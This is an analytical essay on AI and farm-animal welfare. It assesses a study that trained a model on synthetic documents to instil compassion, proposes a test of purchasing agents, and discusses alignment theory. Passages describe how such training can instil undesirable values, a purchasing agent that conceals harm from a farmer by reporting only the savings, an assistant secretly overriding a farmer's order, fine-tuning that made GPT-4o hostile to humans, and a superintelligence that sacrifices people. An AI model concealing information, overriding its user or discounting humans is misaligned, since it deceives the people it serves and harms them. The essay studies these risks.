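More than four-fifths of the advantage disappeared after later training on 2,500 ordinary examples, and nearly all of it after 5,000. The paper lists survival through later training among its contributions, but its abstract reports that the advantage disappears, and the figures support the abstract. Commercial developers use far more than 5,000 examples. They could also use far more documents or mix them in earlier, but the experiment doesn't show whether either change would preserve the advantage.

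Even the large initial gap is hard to interpret. The first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text and the second from 0.19 million, so the amount of text may explain the gap as well as its form does. The second copy's score also rose from 40.4% to 51.7% during training unrelated to animals, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions.

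The choice of judge raises another doubt, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When other models wrote the documents, the trained model scored 37 to 38% instead of 47%. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote better training data, but a judge may also favour answers that resemble its own writing. Nobody has yet checked Gemini's grades against those of human experts.

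#### Effects on other values

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested whether concern for animals would reduce concern for people. They trained another copy of the model on documents about urban density, then gave it and the copy trained on animal documents 15 questions, mostly about compassion for humans. One question was about a homeless man who asks for money outside an office every morning. The copy trained on animal documents did better, and still did better after ordinary training. On ANIMA it scored 55.7%, against 44.8% for the urban-density copy, so the animal content accounted for about 11 points in this comparison.

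The spread to humans is encouraging if it holds up. But the researchers tested it with only fifteen questions, and they report that some answers drifted into gibberish because the models had so little training in conversation. They found no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to misuse or general ability. They ran most of those tests only once per model, so they could have missed a small side effect.

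Linking compassion to being an AI assistant seemed to help, since documents that made this link produced a more compassionate model than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the technique can instil undesirable values as easily as desirable ones. Someone could use it, for example, to teach a model that a good assistant puts its employer's costs first.

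### When a farmer asks for lower costs

In the synthetic documents, attention to welfare brings better results. This is true of treating footrot and keeping litter dry, so a model trained on the documents might give a farmer good advice on both, but it isn't true of crowding. If the farmer's accounts show that a fuller shed earns more, a model that has learned to favour welfare because it is profitable has no reason to favour it there, unless it disputes the accounts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that compassion and efficiency conflict once a farm has made every improvement that serves both.

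No published test seems to have put a language model in charge of livestock, told it to cut costs and recorded what happened to the animals. HarvestBench is the closest, and it suggests that the model would choose the cheaper option, because a farmer's prompt would probably resemble the version that doesn't mention morality. But HarvestBench involves driving over a pig to save fuel, which would be strange on any farm, while advice on flock size or litter is routine. A model's training data may include veterinary guidance and welfare law about such routine decisions, which could make it more careful, but the data also includes a great deal of ordinary farm economics, which could have the opposite effect.

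A test would be fairly inexpensive to run. Suppose an agent buys litter for a shed, and thinner litter would burn the feet of 2,000 more birds. Each burned bird is worth 2p less at slaughter, for a total loss of £40. The tester varies how much money the thinner litter saves.

| Saving on litter | Change in profit | Extra profit per burned bird |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | −£10 | none |
| £140 | +£100 | 5p |
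| £1,040 | +£1,000 | 50p |

An agent that keeps the thick litter in the first case may be doing so only for the money. If it also keeps the thick litter in the second case but switches in the third, it gives each bird's feet a direct weight of between 5p and 50p. The tester could repeat this with and without a sentence about welfare in the prompt, and with reasoning on and off, because both changes made a big difference with the tractors.

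The tester should also read what the agent tells the farmer. An agent that buys the thinner litter could warn her about the 2,000 birds or report only the saving.

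## What the farm case shows about AI values

An AI purchasing agent that buys thinner litter because a farmer asked it to cut costs has made no error, even if 2,000 birds end up with burned feet. People draw up to four conclusions from cases like this: that an obedient system can still do harm, that omissions from an objective last longest when their victims can't object, that AI may learn from the way people treat animals to discount people, and that developers should therefore give AI some concern for animals. The farm evidence supports some of these much better than others.

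### Doing what the operator wants

An obedient system will do harm if its operator wants something that is bad for someone else. On broiler breeding farms, for example, equipment rations the parent birds' feed to keep them on a breeding company's growth curve. The equipment does what the farmer wants, and the birds go hungry for most of their lives.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment, and livestock AI can have one without the other. A system has direct alignment if its goals match its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment if its goals also match society's, "taking into account the welfare of everybody who is impacted by the system". Their example is Mark, who builds software to maximize engagement on a social network and then learns that it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct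 alignment has failed, because he gave the software a narrower goal than he meant. If he carries on regardless, the software is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by studying the software. To tell which failure has occurred on a farm, an outsider likewise has to know what the operator does after learning of the harm.

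"Everybody" may not include a hen. All the victims in Korinek and Balwit's examples are people, and the widest group whose agreement they consider is humanity. They also include affected parties only "to the extent that society views this as desirable", so a hen counts as much as people decide she should.

People often disagree about that, and Korinek and Balwit account for this disagreement. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that, under some reasonable conditions, no method short of dictatorship always turns people's separate rankings into one consistent ranking. They therefore ask only that an AI system respect the rankings on which people generally agree. Suppose 95% of people think a farm should kill a bird that can't stand rather than leave it for days, but they split evenly over whether the invented shed should hold 30,000 birds or 40,000. Software would then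 be socially misaligned if it ignored the dying bird, but not if it helped run the shed with 40,000 birds, even though 3,000 more birds would walk badly there.

Broad public sympathy for animals doesn't close this gap. The UK Government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* reports that 85% of UK adults see a moral duty to safeguard animal welfare, but people who agree on that duty can still disagree about how a flock should be treated. Korinek and Balwit's conclusion that obedient systems can do harm is therefore sound, and it extends further than they take it, because a system can satisfy both its operator and the public consensus and still harm the animals it controls.

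### Remedies for beings who cannot vote, buy or sue

Korinek and Balwit suggest several ways to make AI serve others as well as its operator. Nearly all of these methods normally begin with someone who can complain, spend money or vote.

| Remedy | Who usually starts it | What a hen would need |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A government or company | An instruction to count animals |
| Informal norms | Employees, customers, shareholders | People who know about her and care |
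| Bans and minimum standards | Voters and lawmakers | A law that covers the harm, and inspectors |
| Lawsuits | The injured party | A guardian with the right to sue for her |
| Taxes | A government | A price on the harm |
| Rules for the AI itself | A regulator | A rule about hens in the software |

Lawsuits are the least useful to the hen. Small children can't sue by themselves either, but an adult can sue for them, so the obstacle is the hen's legal status more than her inability to speak for herself. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, holding that the legal procedure her lawyers had used protects only human beings.

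Korinek and Balwit note that a government can pass tax revenue on to the people who were harmed. Hens have no use for money, but a tax can still change how a farm keeps them. In the invented shed, the tax on lame birds made 30,000 birds the most profitable number. Impact assessments could also cover animals, since the environmental assessments on which Korinek and Balwit model them already cover wildlife.

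The most promising remedy for farms may be a rule that applies directly to the software. Korinek and Balwit recommend such rules when an operator ignores society's norms, or means well but can't get the AI to follow them. They note that bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than in the separate decisions of many loan officers. Barn software has the same advantage. The Danish farm was accused of giving its chickens three hours of darkness instead of six. A lighting computer that did not allow schedules with less than six would have made this impossible, and the chickens would not have had to do anything to get their sleep. People still have to want such a rule, so this remedy also protects animals only as far as people care about them.

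### Who gets to object

Harm usually stops when somebody with power learns of it and has a reason to act. Human victims can often supply both. A worker can report a dangerous shed, join a union or leave. Neighbours can fight a planning application. Sustain's *Intensive livestock MIA* (2026) describes four years of work with lawyers and affected communities to halt the spread of factory farming in Britain. The birds in those sheds can struggle, fall ill or push at a door, but a planning committee learns of this only if a person reports it.

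Ammonia allows a fairly direct comparison of the protections for workers and birds, because both breathe it in the same shed. European rules give 20 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour day, as the guide for national limits in all workplaces. The 2007 directive gives the same figure for broilers, which breathe the air day and night, but only on farms that want to keep more than 33 kg of birds per square metre. Lawmakers may have left out less crowded farms because they assumed the air there was cleaner, but the workers' guide covers those farms too.

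Compensation also goes to those who can ask for it. In *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture*, Li describes protesters who interrupted an official at an American farm technology conference in 2024, objecting that the agriculture department had paid the egg and poultry industry more than $1 billion over two years for bird flu losses. More than 96 million chickens had died in the outbreaks, many killed by methods such as shutting off the ventilation, which can take two to three hours to suffocate a bird. Li adds that the payments leave farmers with little financial reason to buy technology that would catch the disease early.

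People do object on animals' behalf, and England's plan to phase out hen cages and farrowing crates is partly their achievement. *Concerns raised over impact of Animal Welfare Strategy on farming* (Ryan, 2025) reports that farming bodies warned of costs to British producers and of imports from farms with lower standards. Unlike the farmers, the hens depended on charities to speak for them. A representative may also leave some animals out. The Vegan Society describes an article arguing that AI guidelines recognize moral concern for animals in general, but that livestock technology denies farmed animals stakeholder status.

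Representatives need information as well, and farms control most of it. Li reports that six American states have passed laws since 2011 against recording on farms. In a poll of Midwestern farmers, data privacy was the second-biggest worry about livestock technology, after cost, so start-ups promise that no one, including themselves, will see a barn's data without permission. In England, by contrast, the government will track and publish breaches of farm welfare law from 2026, according to Animal Equality, a campaign group.

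The animals' silence may not be the only reason some omissions last. Breeders corrected the decline in cows' fertility once it cost farmers money, but the hunger of broiler parents has continued for decades and would be expensive to end. Even if these birds could complain, ending their hunger would still require slower-growing chickens that eat more feed. People who can speak are also ignored for long periods when helping them is expensive. The farm record fits the view that silence prolongs harm, but it can't show by how much, because the animals' silence and the cost of helping them nearly always occur together.

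### Whether AI could learn to discount people

Some people fear that AI will copy the way humans treat animals and treat humans the same way. *Moral extension risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unusual version of this fear, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might use our own justifications for farming to favour "beings that are to us as we are to animals". Such beings might be more intelligent, make richer art and have a greater capacity for happiness. The AI could sacrifice people without being selfish, because it would be acting for the sake of beings it considers more important.

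The general argument needs four premises:

- AI systems learn values from what people do and write.
- Our treatment of animals teaches the rule that more capable beings may discount less capable ones.
- The system adopts this rule for its own decisions, instead of only learning that people follow it.
- Some system becomes more capable than people and has the power to act on the rule.

The first premise is partly true of language models, and many AI researchers take the fourth seriously. The second and third are much harder to defend.

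Human conduct doesn't fit a rule of favouring more capable beings very well, because people protect newborn babies, who can do less than an adult pig, and treat dogs far better than pigs. A rule of favouring the human species fits better. An AI that copied this rule literally would protect people, but one that learned it as "favour your own kind" would put them in danger. Human behaviour supports both readings, much as a hen's choices can fit different accounts of what she wants. The tests by Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that language models weigh mental capacity more than species, which gives the capability rule some support.

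The third premise is mistaken because a model can know a rule without following it. A model trained on history books learns how slaveholders justified slavery, and developers then train it not to endorse those justifications. People also often write in support of values they don't live up to, including equal rights and care for the weak. A model might learn those values without adopting people's conduct. Developers also train models directly to respect people, and they have more reason to do that than to train them to respect chickens.

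Researchers have only begun to test how far a narrow lesson spreads. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then harmful or hostile, and some proposed that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. So a narrow lesson can change how a model treats people, but the stated purpose matters. Writing about farms usually gives a purpose too, such as feeding families, which might make a model less likely to learn a general lesson about the weak. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that compassion can also spread, from animals to people, but they used only fifteen questions.

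A better test would train three copies of one model on documents that defend farming for different reasons: that animals are less intelligent, that they aren't human, or that people need food. None of the documents would discuss how to treat people. Researchers would then ask each copy what a highly capable AI owes to humans. If only the copy trained on the intelligence defence gave worse answers, that would be the evidence the argument lacks. Until someone runs such a test, the danger is possible but has little support, and it is a poor main reason for caring how AI treats animals.

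### Giving AI a concern for animals

The farm case alone can't establish that AI should care about animals, because that conclusion also needs the moral premise that animals' interests matter. With that premise, the argument is fairly strong, because AI systems will make or influence more of the decisions that affect animals, the animals can't ask for protection, and a change to one widely used model affects millions of conversations. The campaigner Sam Tucker-Davis, whose nonprofit Open Paws trains AI to take animals into account, also says that such AI would reduce existential risks to humanity.

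That last claim depends on the doubtful argument about AI learning to discount people. Another problem is that an AI could be benevolent by Peter Singer's standard and still take away things people want to keep. *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes Singer's view that the important question is whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent and produce a better world, even if people didn't control it. The article also considers an AI that serves all sentient life, which might close zoos, ban animal testing or destroy nonessential ecosystems to reduce wild animals' suffering.

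#### How specific the values should be

Anima International, an animal advocacy organization, takes up the choice of values in *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (2026). Developers could give an AI broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, or specific instructions, such as replacing all farming with meat grown from cells. The essay's author becomes less confident as the values get more specific:

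| Statement | Author's confidence |
|---|---|
| AI should treat animals as sentient and weigh them by the best evidence | 98% |
| AI should reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient minds | 85% |
| AI should work to end the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |
| Capacity for welfare rises less than in proportion to the number of neurons | 55% |
| Hens in battery cages have lives worth living | 10% |

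The choice of a single parameter can greatly change an estimate of an animal's capacity for welfare. Suppose that capacity is the animal's number of neurons raised to a power n. With 60 million relevant neurons in a chicken and 16 billion in a person, a chicken's capacity is about 0.004 of a person's if n is 1, 0.06 if n is 0.5, and 0.33 if n is 0.2. A developer who fixed n today could be wrong by a factor of more than 80, and capacity for welfare may not depend on neurons at all.

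The essay presents a dilemma about leaving such questions to a future AI that is wiser than we are. If all sufficiently intelligent minds would reach the same moral truths, fixing our present beliefs in AI could do enormous harm. If they wouldn't, we have no reason to trust an AI's conclusions over our own. For basic moral principles, the essay leans towards the second view, because many intelligent people who believe in fairness give animals almost no weight. The dilemma omits the possibility that an AI could work out the moral truth and have no motive to act on it, so developers would need to instil concern even if intelligence did lead to correct beliefs.

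The paper therefore looks for the smallest set of values that would reliably lead to a good future for animals. One candidate is compassion and fairness toward every being that can suffer. A principle this short would win more support at AI companies, and supporters of protection for digital minds could back it too. However, it would win support partly because it leaves so much undecided. Software that gave the birds in the hypothetical barn a weight of 0.1 could count as compassionate under this principle, even though the birds would hardly be able to walk.

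Training on practical cases would settle more, because people who disagree about theory may still agree on what to do in a particular case. In one of the essay's examples, a company's purchasing agent buys higher-welfare meat and eggs when the extra cost is reasonable, or buys fewer animal products. In another, an agent developing cosmetics avoids painful animal experiments unless the alternative would cause considerable harm. Current models would benefit from such training. A team led by the essay's author found that most of them call animal welfare important when asked, but they vary most in whether they maintain that position when it conflicts with something else or the user pushes back.

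The method has its own difficulties. Judging what is "reasonable" still requires choosing the direct weight that everyone was trying to avoid choosing. Developers would also need so many cases that AI would have to write them, and that AI would need rules about what the model should learn from them. Nobody knows whether a model that learned to buy better eggs would give good answers about using genetic engineering to end predation. The author thinks finding out should be a priority, and suspects that models have context-specific habits more than general values.

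#### Users and voters

A farmer who asks software for the cheapest litter may not want advice about how it affects the birds' feet. If the software secretly ordered a better grade, it would be spending her money to serve someone else's values. One reply is that the usual defence of personal freedom covers choices that mainly affect the person making them, whereas the litter affects 40,000 birds. But this persuades only people who already think that birds matter morally.

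An assistant can avoid most of the conflict by informing the farmer. If it tells her that the cheaper litter would burn the feet of 2,000 more birds, she still makes the decision, but with better information. It could also choose the kinder of two products when they cost the same. Refusing to help with a legal purchase is a much larger intrusion and needs a stronger justification.

Democratic choice raises a similar objection on a larger scale. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who runs an AI becomes a dictator if he is wrong about what society wants. An AI company that decided for everyone how much a chicken matters could be in that position. Leaving animals out also decides for everyone, though, and is hard to reconcile with the view of the 85% of British adults who see a duty to protect animal welfare. That figure supports a modest concern for animals, but it doesn't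 give a company a mandate to have its models work towards ending slaughter, a goal the essay's own author is only 70% confident is right.

A reader of the essay objected to its assumption that humans will eventually drop out of these decisions, arguing that people should still decide which values AI serves even if it becomes far better than they are at predicting consequences. The author replied that people will probably get into the habit of deferring to AI even where they mean to keep control, but conceded that this might be giving up too easily. If people do keep control, they can correct a mistaken value later, so developers have less need to get all of animal ethics right at the start. That favours giving AI a broad, revisable concern for animals rather than a fixed list of outcomes.

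### The same sensors in a sanctuary

Perhaps the problem is farming itself, and AI only makes it easier to see. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch test this idea with an imaginary animal sanctuary. The animals roam free, wearing collars that identify and locate them. AI monitors camera feeds for bullying and illness, adjusts food and water, and gives each animal individual doses of medicine. The sanctuary's only goal is to care for the animals, and the technology helps people do so without replacing them.

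Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch see little wrong with constantly monitoring farm animals. They think rectal sensors might go too far. Constant observation would trouble people, but they say it isn't obvious that a cow has any interest in privacy. They conclude that the ethical problems of farm AI are "not intrinsic to AI" and come from using animals as a means to make money.

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch begin their essay with a real and almost opposite case, the X1, a shipping container full of insects sold by the British start-up Better Origin. The owner adds food waste, and AI controls the insects' feeding and growth and then harvests them. The owner doesn't have to know what is inside. Such a system might keep its animals healthier than a careless person would, yet Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch hold that a machine can only simulate care, because care is a relation between two sentient beings. A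 utilitarian would reply that if the animals fare equally well, nothing of value is missing. The two views agree about the sanctuary, where people and machines both look after the animals, but disagree about the container.

The sanctuary thought experiment shows that AI can monitor animals without harming them. It doesn't show that AI makes no difference on farms. Testing that would require comparing the same farm with and without AI. In the hypothetical shed, a better climate controller made it profitable to keep birds at a higher density, and more of them ended up lame. The profit motive and cheap automation together caused that harm. The sanctuary example also leaves out scarcity. A real sanctuary with two sick goats and money for one operation would have to choose between them, and its software would need to assign a weight to each goat's interests.

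### Restricting farm AI or steering it

Animal advocates disagree about what to do in the meantime. Brown (2024), in *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision livestock farming*, argues that the technology's effect on each animal is uncertain, but that it will clearly increase the number of animals farmed, because farms will buy it mainly when it lowers their costs, and lower costs lead to more animals. He would support even broad bans on such systems in factory farms. If a ban fails, advocates can still press for better uses, whereas removing installed equipment would be much harder.

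Tucker-Davis (2025), in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake*, adds that efficiency makes factory farming harder to replace. Expensive systems favour the largest companies, and regulators come to depend on those companies to explain the data. He argues that advocates should support restrictions, such as a ban on fully automated farms without people on site, but never help improve the technology. In a later comment, he accepted that the spread of PLF is likely, if not inevitable, and that ignoring it altogether would be a mistake.

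The other side starts from how animals already live. Yaman (2024), in *How to Be a Techno-Optimist for Animals*, agrees that competition puts immense pressure on farms to remove any welfare measures, but sees technology as part of the answer. In the subtitle of a later post in his newsletter, *The Optimist's Barn*, he writes that a single animal needs husbandry and "a million animals need technology".

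Li favours steering, and her best example is about calves. Male dairy calves are worth little, so many British farms killed them within days of birth. In 2021 the assurance scheme Red Tractor, which covers 95% of the country's milk, stopped its farms from doing this routinely. Farms turned to semen sorted by sex, which produces fewer male calves and now makes up 75% of dairy semen sales in Britain. The technology had been on sale since the 1990s, so the rule seems to have mattered more than the invention. Li's source for the sudden rise in sales is an investor in the field, and prices may also have contributed. She also describes the Dutch pork company Vion, which gives slaughterhouse footage to a project whose software checks pigs for signs of consciousness after stunning.

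Brown sets aside the technology's effect on each animal as uncertain, but the argument may depend on it. Suppose each animal's life scores −10 and monitoring raises it to −9. If welfare adds up across animals, monitoring does more good than harm unless the number of animals grows by more than 11%. In the earlier hypothetical case, saving feed made chicken 3% cheaper and increased the number of birds by only 1.8%. But if the technology leads to crowding and each life falls to −10.5, total welfare falls even if the number of animals stays the same, and any growth lowers it further.

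Tucker-Davis's argument about replacement has a similar threshold. If factory farming would otherwise end in 40 years with the number of animals constant, the rise from −10 to −9 is a net benefit unless it delays the end by more than 4.4 years. Nobody can estimate that delay with much confidence. If monitoring ever made the animals' lives good, prolonging farming would be a gain on a view that adds up welfare across lives, though not for people who think killing animals for food is wrong.

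Werkheiser (2024), in *The shape of welfare*, argues that people sometimes disagree about livestock technology because they mean different things by welfare. A monitor that keeps a hen healthy in a bare cage improves her welfare if welfare means health, but does little for it if welfare means being able to scratch and nest.

Both camps could support some of the same rules. Brown likes the principles Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose on density and published data, and Tucker-Davis also wants the public to see welfare data. *Ethics of AI in livestock farming* (Baxter et al., 2025) proposes that all livestock technology should "first do no harm". Regulators would have to apply that test to the whole shed, including the number of birds in it. A fixed density limit and monitoring that outsiders can check would give animals much of what the steering camp hopes for and block one of the harms the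 restricting camp fears. These measures would not stop cheaper chicken from increasing the number of farms.

### Where the comparison with other AI breaks down

Farm systems are narrow: a ventilation controller has no concept of a bird and couldn't learn that birds matter. A general-purpose model was trained on text about hens, and the AI travel agents that Brazilek and colleagues tested booked trips that were kinder to animals when the operator mentioned animals. A controller's omissions therefore show little about what a general model would do, unless the model's instructions are just as narrow.

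Many of the omissions in livestock farming are also deliberate. Alignment research often concerns harm that the operator didn't intend, as in the theorem on omitted values. But companies know that the parents of fast-growing chickens go hungry and that crowding makes chickens lame. Livestock farming is therefore better evidence about what operators choose when the harm falls on others than about how hard it is to specify a goal. The decline in cows' fertility, which farmers didn't want, is closer to the accidents that worry researchers.

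Law already limits some of the harm on farms, at least in Europe, and software that runs a barn has to work within those limits. New uses of AI may have no such rules. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance, which once took so much labour that nobody needed a law against watching everyone. Farm law can have a similar gap, since a rule requiring a person on site would once have seemed pointless when somebody had to be there to feed the animals.

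People should be safer than livestock because they write the laws, own the machines and can switch the machines off, and because nobody breeds people for a purpose. But a chicken company needs its birds alive and growing until slaughter, so even an objective that omits welfare protects some of the birds' health. If an AI system could reach its goal without people, its objective would not protect their health even to that extent.
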